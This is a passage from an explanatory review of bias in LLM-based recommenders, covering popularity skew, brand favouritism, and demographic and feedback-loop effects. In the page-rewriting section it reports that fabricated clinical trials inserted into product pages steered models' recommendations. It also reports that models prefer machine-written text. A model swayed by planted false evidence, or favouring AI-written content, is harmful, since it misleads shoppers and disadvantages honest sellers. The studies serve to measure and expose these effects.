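Some generative recommenders write out a product's title instead of an ID. *Decoding Matters* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that such systems had adopted length normalisation, a correction from ordinary text generation that doesn't suit recommendation. Each extra token multiplies a sequence's probability by a number below 1, so long sequences tend to score worse than short ones. To compensate, text-generation software often divides the logarithm of the probability by the sequence's length.

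This correction fails for product titles. Once the model has written enough of a title to identify one product in the catalogue, each remaining token has a probability close to 1. Bao and colleagues call these ghost tokens. They barely change the total but still count towards the length.

| Item | Token probabilities | Item probability | Log score | Log score ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 25% | −1.39 | −0.69 |
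| B | 0.4, 0.5, almost 1, almost 1 | 20% | −1.61 | −0.40 |

Item B is less likely than item A, but it ranks first after the correction because its score of −0.40 is higher. Ghost tokens are common. In Bao and colleagues' data on musical instruments, titles averaged 19.3 tokens with ghost tokens and only 4.3 without them.

Bao and colleagues call this effect amplification bias, but they measure it against the model's own probabilities, not past sales. It favours products with predictable titles, so an obscure product with a long name could gain as much as a best-seller. The problem is now largely historical, because later work such as *IGD* (2025) follows Bao and colleagues in not dividing by length, and dividing by length changes nothing where every semantic ID has the same number of tokens.

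The second problem they identified, homogeneity, has lasted longer. Titles that begin with similar words tend to get similar scores, so one list may include both a PlayStation 3 and a PlayStation 4. Bao and colleagues compared BIGRec, which generates titles, with SASRec. BIGRec's top-ten lists had more similar wording and covered a narrower range of categories. They were also closer to what the user had already bought, which the researchers attributed to LLMs' tendency to copy from their input. Many customers want more of the same category, and Bao and colleagues recommend moderating the effect rather than eliminating it.

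*Expressiveness Limits of Autoregressive Semantic ID Generation in Generative Recommendation* (2026) shows that models that generate semantic IDs tend to give similar probabilities to items that are close together in the tree of tokens, which prevents the models from representing some simple patterns of preference. For example, someone looking for a gardening present might see five nearly identical pairs of secateurs and no gloves. Such a list isn't necessarily biased towards popular items, since all five pairs could be obscure.

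### Ghost, CARE and D3

Yin and colleagues' remedy is a recommender called Ghost, which is unrelated to ghost tokens. It assigns IDs to head items first, then gives each tail item the full ID of the head item it most resembles, plus one or more tokens of its own. The niche secateurs might become (10, 21, 35, 7), so they would compete with the best-seller only where the ID either stops or continues. When the right answer is a tail item, Ghost's training also penalises any probability the model gives to five head items that resemble that item but have quite different IDs.

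In the instruments data, Ghost recommended 9,400 tail items, compared with LC-Rec's 560. The right tail item appeared in Ghost's top ten 1.7% of the time, up from 0.4% with LC-Rec. Ghost therefore made roughly 17 times as many tail recommendations but had only about four times as many successes, and most of the additional recommendations did not match what the user chose next. Across the three datasets, Ghost's overall accuracy was on average 7.5% lower than LC-Rec's.

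Nearly all of the gain in tail accuracy came from the new IDs. With the new IDs but no penalty, the success rate for tail items was still 1.6%. With the penalty but ordinary IDs, it was 0.95%, the same as with neither. Giving tail items longer IDs that did not build on those of head items left it at 0.94%. This is good evidence that the number and position of the branching points matter, even though the paper's formula for their effect is wrong.

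CARE, from Lin and colleagues, is based on a different explanation of the bias. Conventional platforms use simple models to find candidates and more complex ones to rank them, whereas a generative recommender uses the same encoding of the user's history and the same amount of computation for every token, although later tokens require finer distinctions. CARE adds extra computation before each token. It also restricts the early steps to the broad parts of past items' IDs and adds the finer parts later.

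On the video game data, five products out of a catalogue of 11,036 took up 22.8% of the places in TIGER's top-five lists. CARE cut this to 15.2%, which is still a very narrow selection, and the share of correct items in the top ten rose from 5.0% to 5.4%. Training took only about 5% longer on average, and generating recommendations took 1.5% longer. CARE helped less with the first token than with later ones, possibly because users' interests change over time.

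Bao and colleagues' method, D3 (Debiasing-Diversifying Decoding), changes only the search and not the trained model. It drops the length correction, and at each step it combines the LLM's score with that of a helper model, SASRec, which is trained on purchase patterns and does not use the wording of titles. On video games, the share of correct items in the top ten rose from 6.1% to 7.7%. Dropping the correction alone raised it to 7.3%, and adding the helper alone raised it to 6.6%. The helper also made the recommended categories more varied. D3 requires running a second model, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that generating titles is slow for practical use. They did not test whether D3 reduces popularity bias, and a helper trained on past purchases could introduce some.

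The evidence for all three remedies comes from old records, mostly Amazon reviews, and no customer saw the resulting lists. The tests count a niche recommendation as a failure if the person never came across the product, even if they would have liked it. They also treat the generative model's output as the final list, whereas on services such as YouTube other models rank the candidates afterwards and could reduce the skew towards popular items or add to it.

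Zou and colleagues did test their method on a live system, Alibaba's platform. It combines parallel IDs with a search that lowers the scores of popular tokens and favours items close to the user's interests, and it accepts items whose IDs only partly match the generated code. The share of exposure going to tail items rose by 4.0%, the click rate by 1.1% and advertising revenue by 1.3%. A shop can therefore show more niche products without losing money. Clicks and revenue don't measure whether customers were happier with what they found, and the researchers didn't ask them in any of these studies.

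## Which sellers and which users lose out

When somebody asks a chatbot for the best running shoes, it usually names a few brands, and the makers of all the others lose a chance of a sale. The answer may also depend on who is asking, so two people with the same needs can get different advice. Researchers test for both problems by changing only a brand name or a personal trait and checking whether the answer changes.

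### How often AI search names popular brands

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 shopping questions to the AI search engines GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. The questions came from Google searches in Italy about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. A typical one asked which motorbike insurance to choose, and none named a brand. Each engine answered every question ten times with web search on and ten times with it off. The researchers repeated this with each of three short descriptions of the buyer, for a total of 19,200 answers.

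The study covered 1,176 brands that at least one engine had mentioned five or more times, and measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy googled its name. With web search on, the engines mentioned brands in the most popular fifth, and cited their websites, 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as they did for the average brand.

Monaco and colleagues see this as favouritism towards market leaders, but the engines did not amplify the leaders' advantage in Google searches. If mentions were in proportion to searches, a brand with ten times the searches would get ten times the mentions. Instead, its mention rate was higher by only about half of the average brand's rate. The engines therefore spread their mentions more evenly than the public spreads its searches, at least among the brands they mention. Brands that hardly ever came up are missing from the data, so the full skew is probably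 larger. The researchers had no sales figures and did not compare the answers with ordinary search results. All the answers also came from a single day, so despite the paper's title they cannot show popular brands becoming more popular.

Letting the engine search the live web, rather than rely only on what it learned in training, made no overall difference to lesser-known brands. For every tenfold increase in Google searches for a brand, it appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with web search off and 0.89 more with it on. With GPT-5.5, however, web search made the skew toward well-known brands steeper for insurance and slightly flatter for travel. Gemini searched the web in only 44% of the calls where it could have.

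Part of the explanation may be that engines search for brands they learned about in training. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it receives any results. In travel, its first round of searches named 45% of the most popular brands that later appeared in its answer, but only 7% of the least popular ones. The gap was much smaller in insurance, at 8% and 1%.

The skew was smaller when the engines had a description of the buyer. Without one, a tenfold increase in searches brought 0.98 more mentions per hundred answers. With three sentences on the buyer's stage of life, experience and attitude to price, the same increase brought between 0.80 and 0.89 more, although one of the three reductions was not statistically significant. People who tell a chatbot about their circumstances may therefore get less skewed answers than the ones given to these bare questions.

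### What an unknown name costs

An audit cannot show whether an engine favours a brand for its name or for what it sells. Monaco and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with the same three models and DeepSeek V3.2, all with web search off. Each model read a question and five real product pages, then ranked the pages. The researchers changed the brand name, product name and web address on one page and kept every other word. They did this for 24 questions and varied the order of the pages.

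| Change to the page | Places gained, out of five |
|---|---|
| Real brand and product instead of invented ones | 0.44 |
| Less popular real brand instead of an invented one | 0.19 |
| More popular real brand instead of a less popular one | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Rewritten text instead of the original | 0.02 (not significant) |

The second and third comparisons used an invented product name on both versions of the page. The page's average rank was 3.21 with the product's real name and 3.65 with an invented one. All four models ranked the page lower with the invented name, by between 0.24 places (DeepSeek) and 0.57 places (GPT-5.5). For comparison, a page ranked 0.27 places higher when it came first in the input than when it came last.

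An unknown brand was at a disadvantage, but a famous brand did no better than a real brand that fewer people search for. This makes it harder to explain the skew in the audit by how models rate pages after reading them. Popularity may matter more earlier, when the model selects which brands to look for or mention.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found what looks like a much larger effect. They described ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. However, small differences in rating or price could offset this advantage. On average, an invented brand won half of its head-to-head trials once its rating was 0.075 stars higher or its price was 7.3% lower.

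The results behind that average differed widely between models. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage in the experiment, it won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 22% with Claude. Even with larger rating advantages, it never won more than about 43% of the time with Claude. Chu and Hou calculate that brand accounted for 1.2% of the variation in rankings, while price, ratings and reviews accounted for 82.4%. Those shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, so they do not describe a real market.

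The two experiments are consistent, because even a slight preference for a known name can decide every trial when products are identical. Monaco and colleagues' pages described products that differed, and the name moved a page by less than half a place. Someone comparing secateurs is usually closer to the second situation. Both experiments show that an unfamiliar name alone can hold a new company back.

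A familiar brand name can also hurt a seller. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, gave models descriptions of five products and either showed or hid the brand names. With the names shown, GPT-5.4 nano put the internet provider Spectrum in its top three 33 percentage points less often and Google Fiber 12 points more often. Many of the questions were about fibre, and Spectrum is known for cable. In another version, they stated in the prompt that the names were random and carried no information, but the same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

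### Why studies of page rewriting disagree

Companies now rewrite their web pages to appear more often in AI answers, which marketers call generative engine optimisation. The 2024 paper that introduced the method reported gains in visibility of up to 40%, according to Chu and Hou. Monaco and colleagues found almost no gain when they used GPT-5.5 to give pages a clearer structure, more fluent prose or a more authoritative tone. They kept a rewrite only if it preserved every fact and stayed within 15% of the original length. The average gain was 0.02 places, and the margin of error ruled out a gain above 0.05.

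One reason for the disagreement is that some rewrites add claims. Chu and Hou gave an invented skincare brand the same specifications as a real one, then added a fabricated clinical trial. The invented brand's win rate rose from about 4% to 73%, roughly the effect of an extra 0.17 stars. Customer testimonials raised it to 51%, but warnings about limited stock raised it only to 12%. Apparent evidence influenced the models much more than sales pressure did. Claude was the least susceptible of the three models, and when the claims became more aggressive, the invented brand's win rate with Claude fell from 55% to 9%.

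Another reason is that many experiments give the model a fixed set of pages, whereas a live engine has to find a page before it can cite it. Over 90 days, Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers to questions about home internet in the US and about specialist business software. They then asked the engines the home internet questions again to see which pages their searches returned. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.4 nano, retrieved 26 pages for a typical question and cited three. It cited only pages that its own search had returned.

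How often and how high a page appeared in those searches explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same website. The properties of the page itself explained 2.8%. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a page has to come up in a search before ChatGPT can cite it. The search step also mattered in a small test by Chu and Hou, where the retrieval software passed on only the five products whose descriptions best matched the query. The real brand was never among them, so its share of recommendations fell from 100% to zero.

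Rewriting may help a page at this step if it brings the text closer to what people ask. In Chen and Koudas' data, pages with a paragraph that closely matched users' questions received more citations than other pages on the same website. The evidence was weaker for the usual marketing advice, such as adding a block of frequently asked questions. Pages with such a block had 18.1% more citations across all websites, but 3.4% fewer when compared with other pages on the same website, a difference that could easily be chance. Websites that follow such advice tend to get more citations for other reasons, so comparing one website with another will overstate the advice's effect.

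A small company, such as a new maker of secateurs, may gain more from what gardening reviewers write about it than from the wording of its own page. For little-known software vendors, the odds that ChatGPT named a vendor were about 40 times higher when an independent page it cited also named that vendor. For large internet providers, the odds were about four times higher. These are correlations, so they don't show that the independent pages caused ChatGPT to name the companies.

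If many companies make the same claims, the advantage disappears. In Chu and Hou's experiment, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one invented brand cited a fabricated trial, but recovered to 94% when all nine invented brands did so. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had acted. The comparison does not quite fit, because the invented brands went from no recommendations to about 0.7% each. Shoppers are worse off, since nine of the ten descriptions now cite trials that never took place.

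### Preference for text written by models

Sellers who write their own descriptions may face a further disadvantage. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had LLMs write new descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, using facts extracted from the human-written originals. The same or other LLMs then chose between the two versions of each product, shown in both orders. When GPT-4 had written the new version, the LLMs chose it 89% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

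| What GPT-4 described | LLMs choosing its version | People choosing its version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People mildly preferred GPT-4's text about papers and films, and the models chose it more often than people did. For products, the models' choices reversed people's preference. With text from the older GPT-3.5, the gap between models and people disappeared for films. The human baseline is weak because it comes from 13 research assistants, with six judging each kind of item.

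Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the models might be responding to style or better writing rather than to who wrote the text. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues agreed that more human judges were needed, but answered that they define the bias as the amount by which models' preference for machine-written text exceeds people's, a definition that doesn't depend on the cause. For sellers, this answer is reasonable, because a shop loses the sale whether the model reacts to style or to authorship.

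Which sellers benefit depends on whether each model prefers its own writing or machine-written text in general. If each model preferred its own, sellers would have to guess which assistant their customers use. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed the same data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text, so the models seem to share a general preference for machine-written prose. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reported that LLMs strongly preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones. In its simulations, job applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Because the comparison is with human writing, it cannot show whether a model prefers its own text or any machine-written text. Simple measures, such as telling the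 model to ignore where a résumé came from, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

These results seem to conflict with Monaco and colleagues' finding that rewriting a page with GPT-5.5 gave it almost no advantage, even when GPT-5.5 did the ranking. The most likely explanation is again that small preferences decide ties. Laurito and colleagues offered the models two descriptions of the same product, which differed mainly in the writing. They also tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the preference may have weakened since. The 89% figure therefore may not apply to a current shopping assistant comparing different products.

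Search software can favour machine-written text before a chatbot reads anything. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that earlier work had found this preference, called source bias, for text, images and video. The bias seems to come from training rather than from the technology itself. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found it to be strongest in systems trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, and giving other systems the same training moved them towards machine-written text. Developers could therefore intervene by changing that training.

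Models may also favour AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that AI featured in most lists of recommended investments, courses, careers and start-ups, and usually ranked first when it appeared. Models also predicted a salary about 10% higher when a job was given an AI-related title and nothing else changed. A university that sells an AI degree may therefore have an advantage over one that sells a similar computing degree.

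### Changing one trait at a time

The paired-profile test checks for bias between users, much as Monaco and colleagues' experiment did between brands. It compares the answers to two requests that are identical except for one user trait, such as gender, so a consistent difference must come from that trait. The method is adapted from studies that sent employers the same job application under different names. Two benchmarks first applied it to LLM recommenders. FaiRLLM (2023) compared ChatGPT's suggestions for a fan of a particular singer or film director with its suggestions for, for example, a female fan of the same person. CFaiRLLM (2024) also considered what users had liked, because two lists can differ and still suit their users equally well.

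Treating users differently can be fair. In Monaco and colleagues' audit, when buyers said they wanted to spend as little as possible, the engines included a price word in their fashion, sport and travel searches at least 86% of the time, compared with between 25% and 46% when there was no description of the buyer. This is personalisation, because the information bears on the request and most people who say this would want it used that way. Stereotyping replaces what a person has said, or could easily have been asked, with a belief about their group. A good way to tell the two apart is to give the system better information about the person and see whether the difference goes away.

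### Richer and poorer students

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) analyses over 25,000 university recommendations from three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The researchers invented 360 students by combining 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of wealth. Each student asked for three universities with master's programmes where they had a good chance of acceptance.

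All three models recommended less prestigious universities to poorer students. Shailya and colleagues score prestige from 0 to 1, based on a university's place in the QS world ranking. Mistral's recommendations averaged 0.96 for rich students and 0.57 for poor ones, equivalent to about 44th and about 513th place. Llama's averaged 0.90 for rich students and 0.79 for poor ones, and Gemma's 0.65 and 0.55.

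Some of this could be welcome personalisation, since fees matter to a student with little money. But the request was about the chance of acceptance, which depends more on grades, and prestigious universities often offer scholarships. A good adviser would mention both affordable and prestigious universities. The paper also scores each university's accessibility by its distance from the student's home country, but these figures look unreliable. Gemma's average for rich students is 0.125, which is lower than the 0.135 that the stated formula gives even for a university on the opposite side of the Earth.

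The same pattern appears in newer models. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and two from DeepSeek. Each model played an experienced school counsellor, read a short description of a pupil and answered questions on a four-point scale. The descriptions either said "a student" or named one of 14 groups, such as "low-income" or "Asian female". Across 243,000 answers, the study compared each group with the plain "student" in 756 combinations of group, topic and level of detail, and found significant differences in 111 (14.7%).

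Income produced the largest and most consistent differences. When the models judged what pupils would do after school with no other information about them, they rated low-income pupils 0.59 points lower than pupils described only as "student", and affluent pupils 0.39 points higher. That 0.98-point gap is about a third of the scale's range.

Giving the models a pupil's ordinary grades and attendance figures removed most of the difference. For income groups, the average difference fell from 0.31 points with only a label to 0.08 with those figures. This suggests that the models use income as a stand-in for facts they lack, and that a system could avoid much of the problem by asking for grades. DeepSeek's reasoning model was an exception, and its ratings stayed well above the baseline even when it had the figures.

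Both studies show that a label alone can change an LLM's advice, but neither shows that LLMs amplify inequality. Teachers also expect less of poorer pupils, as Adamczyk and colleagues note, and richer students do go to more prestigious universities. To show amplification, the researchers would have had to compare the LLMs' advice with human counsellors' answers to the same questions, or with records of where similar students enrolled.

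How far this applies to current products is uncertain. The models that Shailya and colleagues tested were small and are now old. In the counselling study, GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with a significant overall difference for only one of the 14 groups, while Grok's answers differed most between rich and poor pupils. The prompts were also artificial, because the models had to answer with a single letter and could not ask a question or mention a scholarship, as a chatbot in normal use might.

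### Nationality, gender and race

The university study does show amplification in which countries the models favor. Depending on the model, 52% to 80% of recommendations were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom, which have 19% of the universities in the QS ranking. India has about 46 universities in the ranking, of which Llama recommended one and the other two models recommended none. However, this baseline only counts universities. A better baseline would be where international students go, and the US and the UK would have a larger share of those students than of ranked universities.

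Because of this skew, Indian universities lose applicants and students miss options closer to home. Asking for universities within reach of home did not reliably help. India and Brazil still scored zero for representation with all three models, and Llama's scores for Germany, Italy and Japan dropped to zero.

The evidence on gender comes closer to plain stereotyping. The models steered men towards engineering and computer science, women towards social sciences, and transgender students towards gender studies and social work. Even when students said they were studying engineering and had strong academic records, women and transgender students still received many suggestions in social policy. The models still gave weight to gender when they had better information, which a female engineer would have little reason to endorse.

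Race had less predictable effects in the counselling study, and some groups did better than the plain "student". When the models knew only the label, they rated the college prospects of Asian girls 0.36 points higher and those of African American girls 0.37 points higher. They gave Hispanic boys lower ratings for extracurricular activities. The result for Asian girls matches a known stereotype among teachers, but the one for African American girls contrasts with the low expectations documented in earlier research. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that training may have overcorrected for bias.

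The baseline, a "student" with no stated background, may explain part of this. When a description was vague and negative, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", the models rated nearly every group above that baseline. Mentioning any background may make a model more lenient, so comparing groups with one another would be safer than comparing each with the baseline.

*Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Xu, Potka and Thomo, 2026) covers shopping directly, but its evidence is the weakest. The researchers asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, 15 times each, for 225 responses in total. Typical words included "hair", "oil" and "beard" in the suggestions for Black people, "rice", "tea" and "facial" in those for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" in those for White people. Software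 could usually identify the racial group from the text, even after the researchers removed explicit references to race and gender.

The prompt made this outcome likely because it gave GPT-4o only the name of the group and an instruction to explain why people in that group would need each product. The model had little to go on except generalisations. The study also had no version of the prompt without a trait, and no sales data to show whether GPT-4o exaggerated real differences in what people buy. The paper contradicts itself on gender. Its table lists distinctive words for men, such as "shaver" and "speaker", and none for women. The text reverses this, and the words it attributes to women are the ones another table lists for White people.

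Some of these suggestions could still be useful. A Black customer who asks for shampoo may be glad of products made for their hair type, and might be annoyed to have to specify it, but would gain nothing from an answer shaped by race when asking for headphones. Xu and colleagues' design can't be used to distinguish these cases, because nobody in it asks for anything in particular.

Few real shoppers begin by stating their race and gender. An assistant is more likely to pick up these traits from saved memories, a name or a passing remark, and then answer a question unrelated to them. None of these three studies tested this situation.

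## What happens when recommendations feed back into training

A recommender learns from people's choices, which are mostly limited to what it showed them. For example, a shop's system recommends products, customers buy some of them, and engineers retrain the system on the purchase log. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

Suppose a shop shows one pair of secateurs to 70 of 100 customers and a rival pair to the other 30, and half of each group buys. The log records 35 sales against 15, so the first pair looks more than twice as popular, although customers were equally likely to buy either pair when shown it. A system that copies these proportions keeps showing the first pair to 70% of customers. If the system instead multiplies the odds of showing the first pair by 1.5 in each round of training, that pair's share rises to 78% after one round and 84% after two.

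In the ordinary loop, the log records only what customers actually buy. An LLM that writes customer profiles, or invents purchases for products that have none, adds its own guesses to the training data. If a profile wrongly describes someone as a professional gardener, the system recommends professional tools, and any purchase that follows seems to confirm the profile.

### Five rounds of retraining

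In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee followed such errors through repeated training. They used film ratings from MovieLens and records of books on Amazon and businesses on Yelp. They trained each system on the earlier part of the log and divided the rest into five periods. If a user had actually watched eight films in a period, the system recommended eight, and the simulation added those to the log as if the user had watched them. They then retrained the system before the next period.

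Three systems used LLMs in different ways. One used GPT-4o to invent interactions for items that had none. Another used it to write profiles of users and items. The third used OPT-6.7B, an older and much smaller open model, to recommend items directly.

A mixing coefficient, α, sets what share of the new data comes from the recommender. If a user has K items in a period, αK (rounded down) are recommendations, and the rest are a random sample of what the user actually chose. The main runs set α to 1, so the simulated users consume everything the system recommends and nothing else. The researchers describe this as a stress test rather than a realistic condition.

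The profiles were often wrong. GPT-4o's guesses did not match the self-reported occupation of 93% of MovieLens users, the age of 74% or the gender of 25%. The occupation errors included jobs that were not on the dataset's list, such as "film critic", as well as ordinary wrong guesses. A high error rate is unsurprising because films reveal little about a person's job, but the system still trained on the guesses. Running the same prompt twice also produced a different age for 21% of film users. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B made similar mistakes, including giving "film enthusiast" as an occupation.

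When OPT-6.7B recommended items directly, 4% of the films, 7% of the books and 13% of the Yelp businesses did not exist. One of the invented businesses was "BistroChili's". A current assistant with access to a catalogue would probably invent far fewer.

Most of these errors persisted over the five periods without growing much. The error rate for occupations stayed above 93%. The share of film users whom the profiles labelled male rose from 85.9% to 86.8%, and among book users it fell from 12.4% to 11.9%, so in both cases an existing skew grew by less than one percentage point. But the popularity gap between recommended items and those users chose kept widening, although the system that recommended items directly had not added to it at the start.

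Replacing half of the recommendations with users' real choices weakened these patterns but did not remove them. It had a larger effect on accuracy. When the direct recommender was trained only on its own output, its recall on films (the share of users' real choices that it found) fell by up to 6.2% over the five periods. When half of that output was replaced with real choices, recall rose by 23.7%. Real choices therefore seem to correct the system strongly, but these came from people who had never seen the recommendations. Customers of a working shop choose partly because of what it shows them, so their purchases would probably correct the system less.

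### Groups that move apart inside the model

A model represents each user as a list of numbers. The researchers used these lists from the final period to sort the film users into two groups, then measured how far apart the centres of the same two groups had been earlier. With the direct recommender, the distance grew from 3.73 to 9.29. With LightGCN, a conventional system, the groups separated much less or not at all.

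Part of this growth may come from choosing the groups based on where people end up. People who wander at random from the same spot also appear to separate when they are grouped by where they finish. LightGCN went through the same procedure, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the distances also grow if all the numbers in a model get larger, and distances in two different models are not on the same scale.

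The separation, whatever its cause, happened inside the model. The users had rated their films between 2000 and 2003 and never saw the system's recommendations, so the recommendations could not have influenced them. The two groups had almost identical tastes in genre and received a similar mix of popular and obscure films, whereas LightGCN's groups differed in both respects. The experiment contains no evidence that anyone's tastes or opinions moved apart, although the researchers describe the result as a form of polarisation. Separation could still harm users if similar people began to receive different recommendations for no good reason.

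The researchers think this happens because the model comes to rely on its own earlier output. For 86% to 92% of users, the model gave the most weight to an item that the simulation had added to their history. In the half-human setting, this was true for 45% to 65% of users. These figures mean little without knowing what share of the history the model read was made up of added items. If it read mostly recent items, about half of them would have been recommendations in the half-human setting, and a model with no preference for its own output would have given the most weight to a recommendation for about 50% of users.

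### Simulated shoppers who can choose

*EchoTrace*'s users accept whatever they get, but *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who choose among products. An LLM, Qwen3-8B, played about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys, using profiles based on real Amazon histories. In each cycle, every buyer picked one of five products, and the system retrained on the picks. The researchers ran 15 cycles with two conventional recommenders and two generative ones that use item codes.

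| System | Overlap between users, office products | Overlap between users, toys | Concentration on a few toys, first to last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.60 to 0.91 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.90 to 0.92 |

Overlap is the number of products on both of two users' lists divided by the number on at least one of them, averaged over all pairs of users in the last cycle. SASRec's overlap was 0.223, so two buyers of office products shared, on average, nearly two of their five recommendations. OneRec's was 0.064, which is fewer than one shared recommendation. Concentration is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product is recommended equally often and close to 1 when a few products make up nearly all the recommendations.

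Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally narrow people's choices less than conventional ones do. The office data support this conclusion. The range of product categories each user saw also shrank more slowly with the generative systems in most of the comparisons. The toy data are less favourable to the generative systems. OneRec ended with more overlap than any other system, and concentration rose less with the generative systems largely because it was above 0.9 from the first cycle. The maker of a little-known toy would have been worse off with either generative system than with a conventional one, both at the start and at the end.

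The narrowing happened mostly in the first, broadest token of the item code. When TIGER recommended office products, the ten most common first tokens accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. Variety in the third token fell much less. A user might therefore still see several different staplers but no longer see any desk lamps. Larger models narrowed less. On toys, the 3-billion-parameter version of OneRec still used 129 of the 256 possible first tokens at the end, compared with 63 for the half-billion-parameter version.

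Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they did not check the simulated buyers against real ones. The buyers also had to pick one of the five products and could not leave the shop or search for something else.

A good simulation also needs a version in which nobody follows the recommendations, because people may narrow their choices on their own. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening with eight conventional recommenders, and varies how often users take a recommendation, from never to always. Each user's consumption became less varied over time at every setting, even when users never took a recommendation.

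Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop, but recommendations cannot have caused it where nobody followed them. A more likely cause is their rule for independent choices, which drew 40% of a user's options from the user's own favourites and another 40% from items popular with everyone. At the end of the two years, users who followed recommendations more often consumed a wider variety of items, clearly on Last.fm and slightly on Amazon. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reported this increase in individual variety but not the decline over time.

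Recommendations affected the market as a whole. On Amazon, one recommender raised the concentration of purchases from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody did. When users followed it 80% of the time instead of 20%, they bought 36% more coffee and 86% fewer electrical outlets. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the similarity between users' purchases. These effects were much smaller on Last.fm, where one recommender brought new listeners to niche music.

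### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Studies of news and politics use two terms for similar narrowing. A filter bubble forms when a system keeps showing people what fits their tastes or views, so they rarely see anything else. In an echo chamber, people may know about other views, but their group has excluded and discredited those who hold them. Deldjoo and colleagues separate the two because they need different remedies. More varied recommendations could help someone in a filter bubble, but could entrench the views of someone in an echo chamber.

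Many researchers don't distinguish between the two. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "echo chamber" for both. It reviewed 129 studies and found that their results depended heavily on the method. Studies of who connects with whom on social media often found echo chambers, while surveys and studies of everything people read or watch tended not to. Both results could be right, since someone with a one-sided feed may also watch the television news.

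Experiments with real people have also produced mixed results. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and gave some participants more partisan recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they detected no polarising effect on attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments cannot rule out effects that build up over months.

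*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023 that randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Users who switched to the algorithm became more active and moved towards conservative positions. They also began to follow conservative activists, and kept following them after switching the algorithm off. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but the average shift was in one direction, whereas a filter bubble would push people on each side further towards their own.

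### Content made to match a taste

On a conventional feed, a person with very particular views will eventually run out of posts that match them, and the feed has to show something else. Deldjoo and colleagues argue that a generative recommender could remove this limit by making new content to fit each person's predicted tastes and opinions. As this content fills more of the feed, it leaves less room for posts that other people also see. In an echo chamber, the system could supply members with new arguments and fabricated evidence for what they already believe.

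Kuaishou's video generator already trains on viewers' reactions, but the revenue gain its makers reported gives no indication of whether viewers' feeds became narrower.

Deldjoo and colleagues suggest that the same ability could also help build common ground, because a system could present an opposing view in terms that a particular reader finds reasonable. Whether it would do so depends on what its developers reward. If they reward only clicks, the system will keep recommending such content only if people click on it.

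People seem to like agreement when a system offers it. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), participants in online discussions could pick AI-written replies that agreed, disagreed or were neutral. Of the 1,197 replies they picked, 49% agreed and 21% disagreed. A system trained on these choices would learn to suggest more agreement. That could make conversations friendlier without necessarily making them narrower, because agreeing with somebody else's post is different from hearing one's own opinion repeated.

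### Asking a chatbot instead of a search engine

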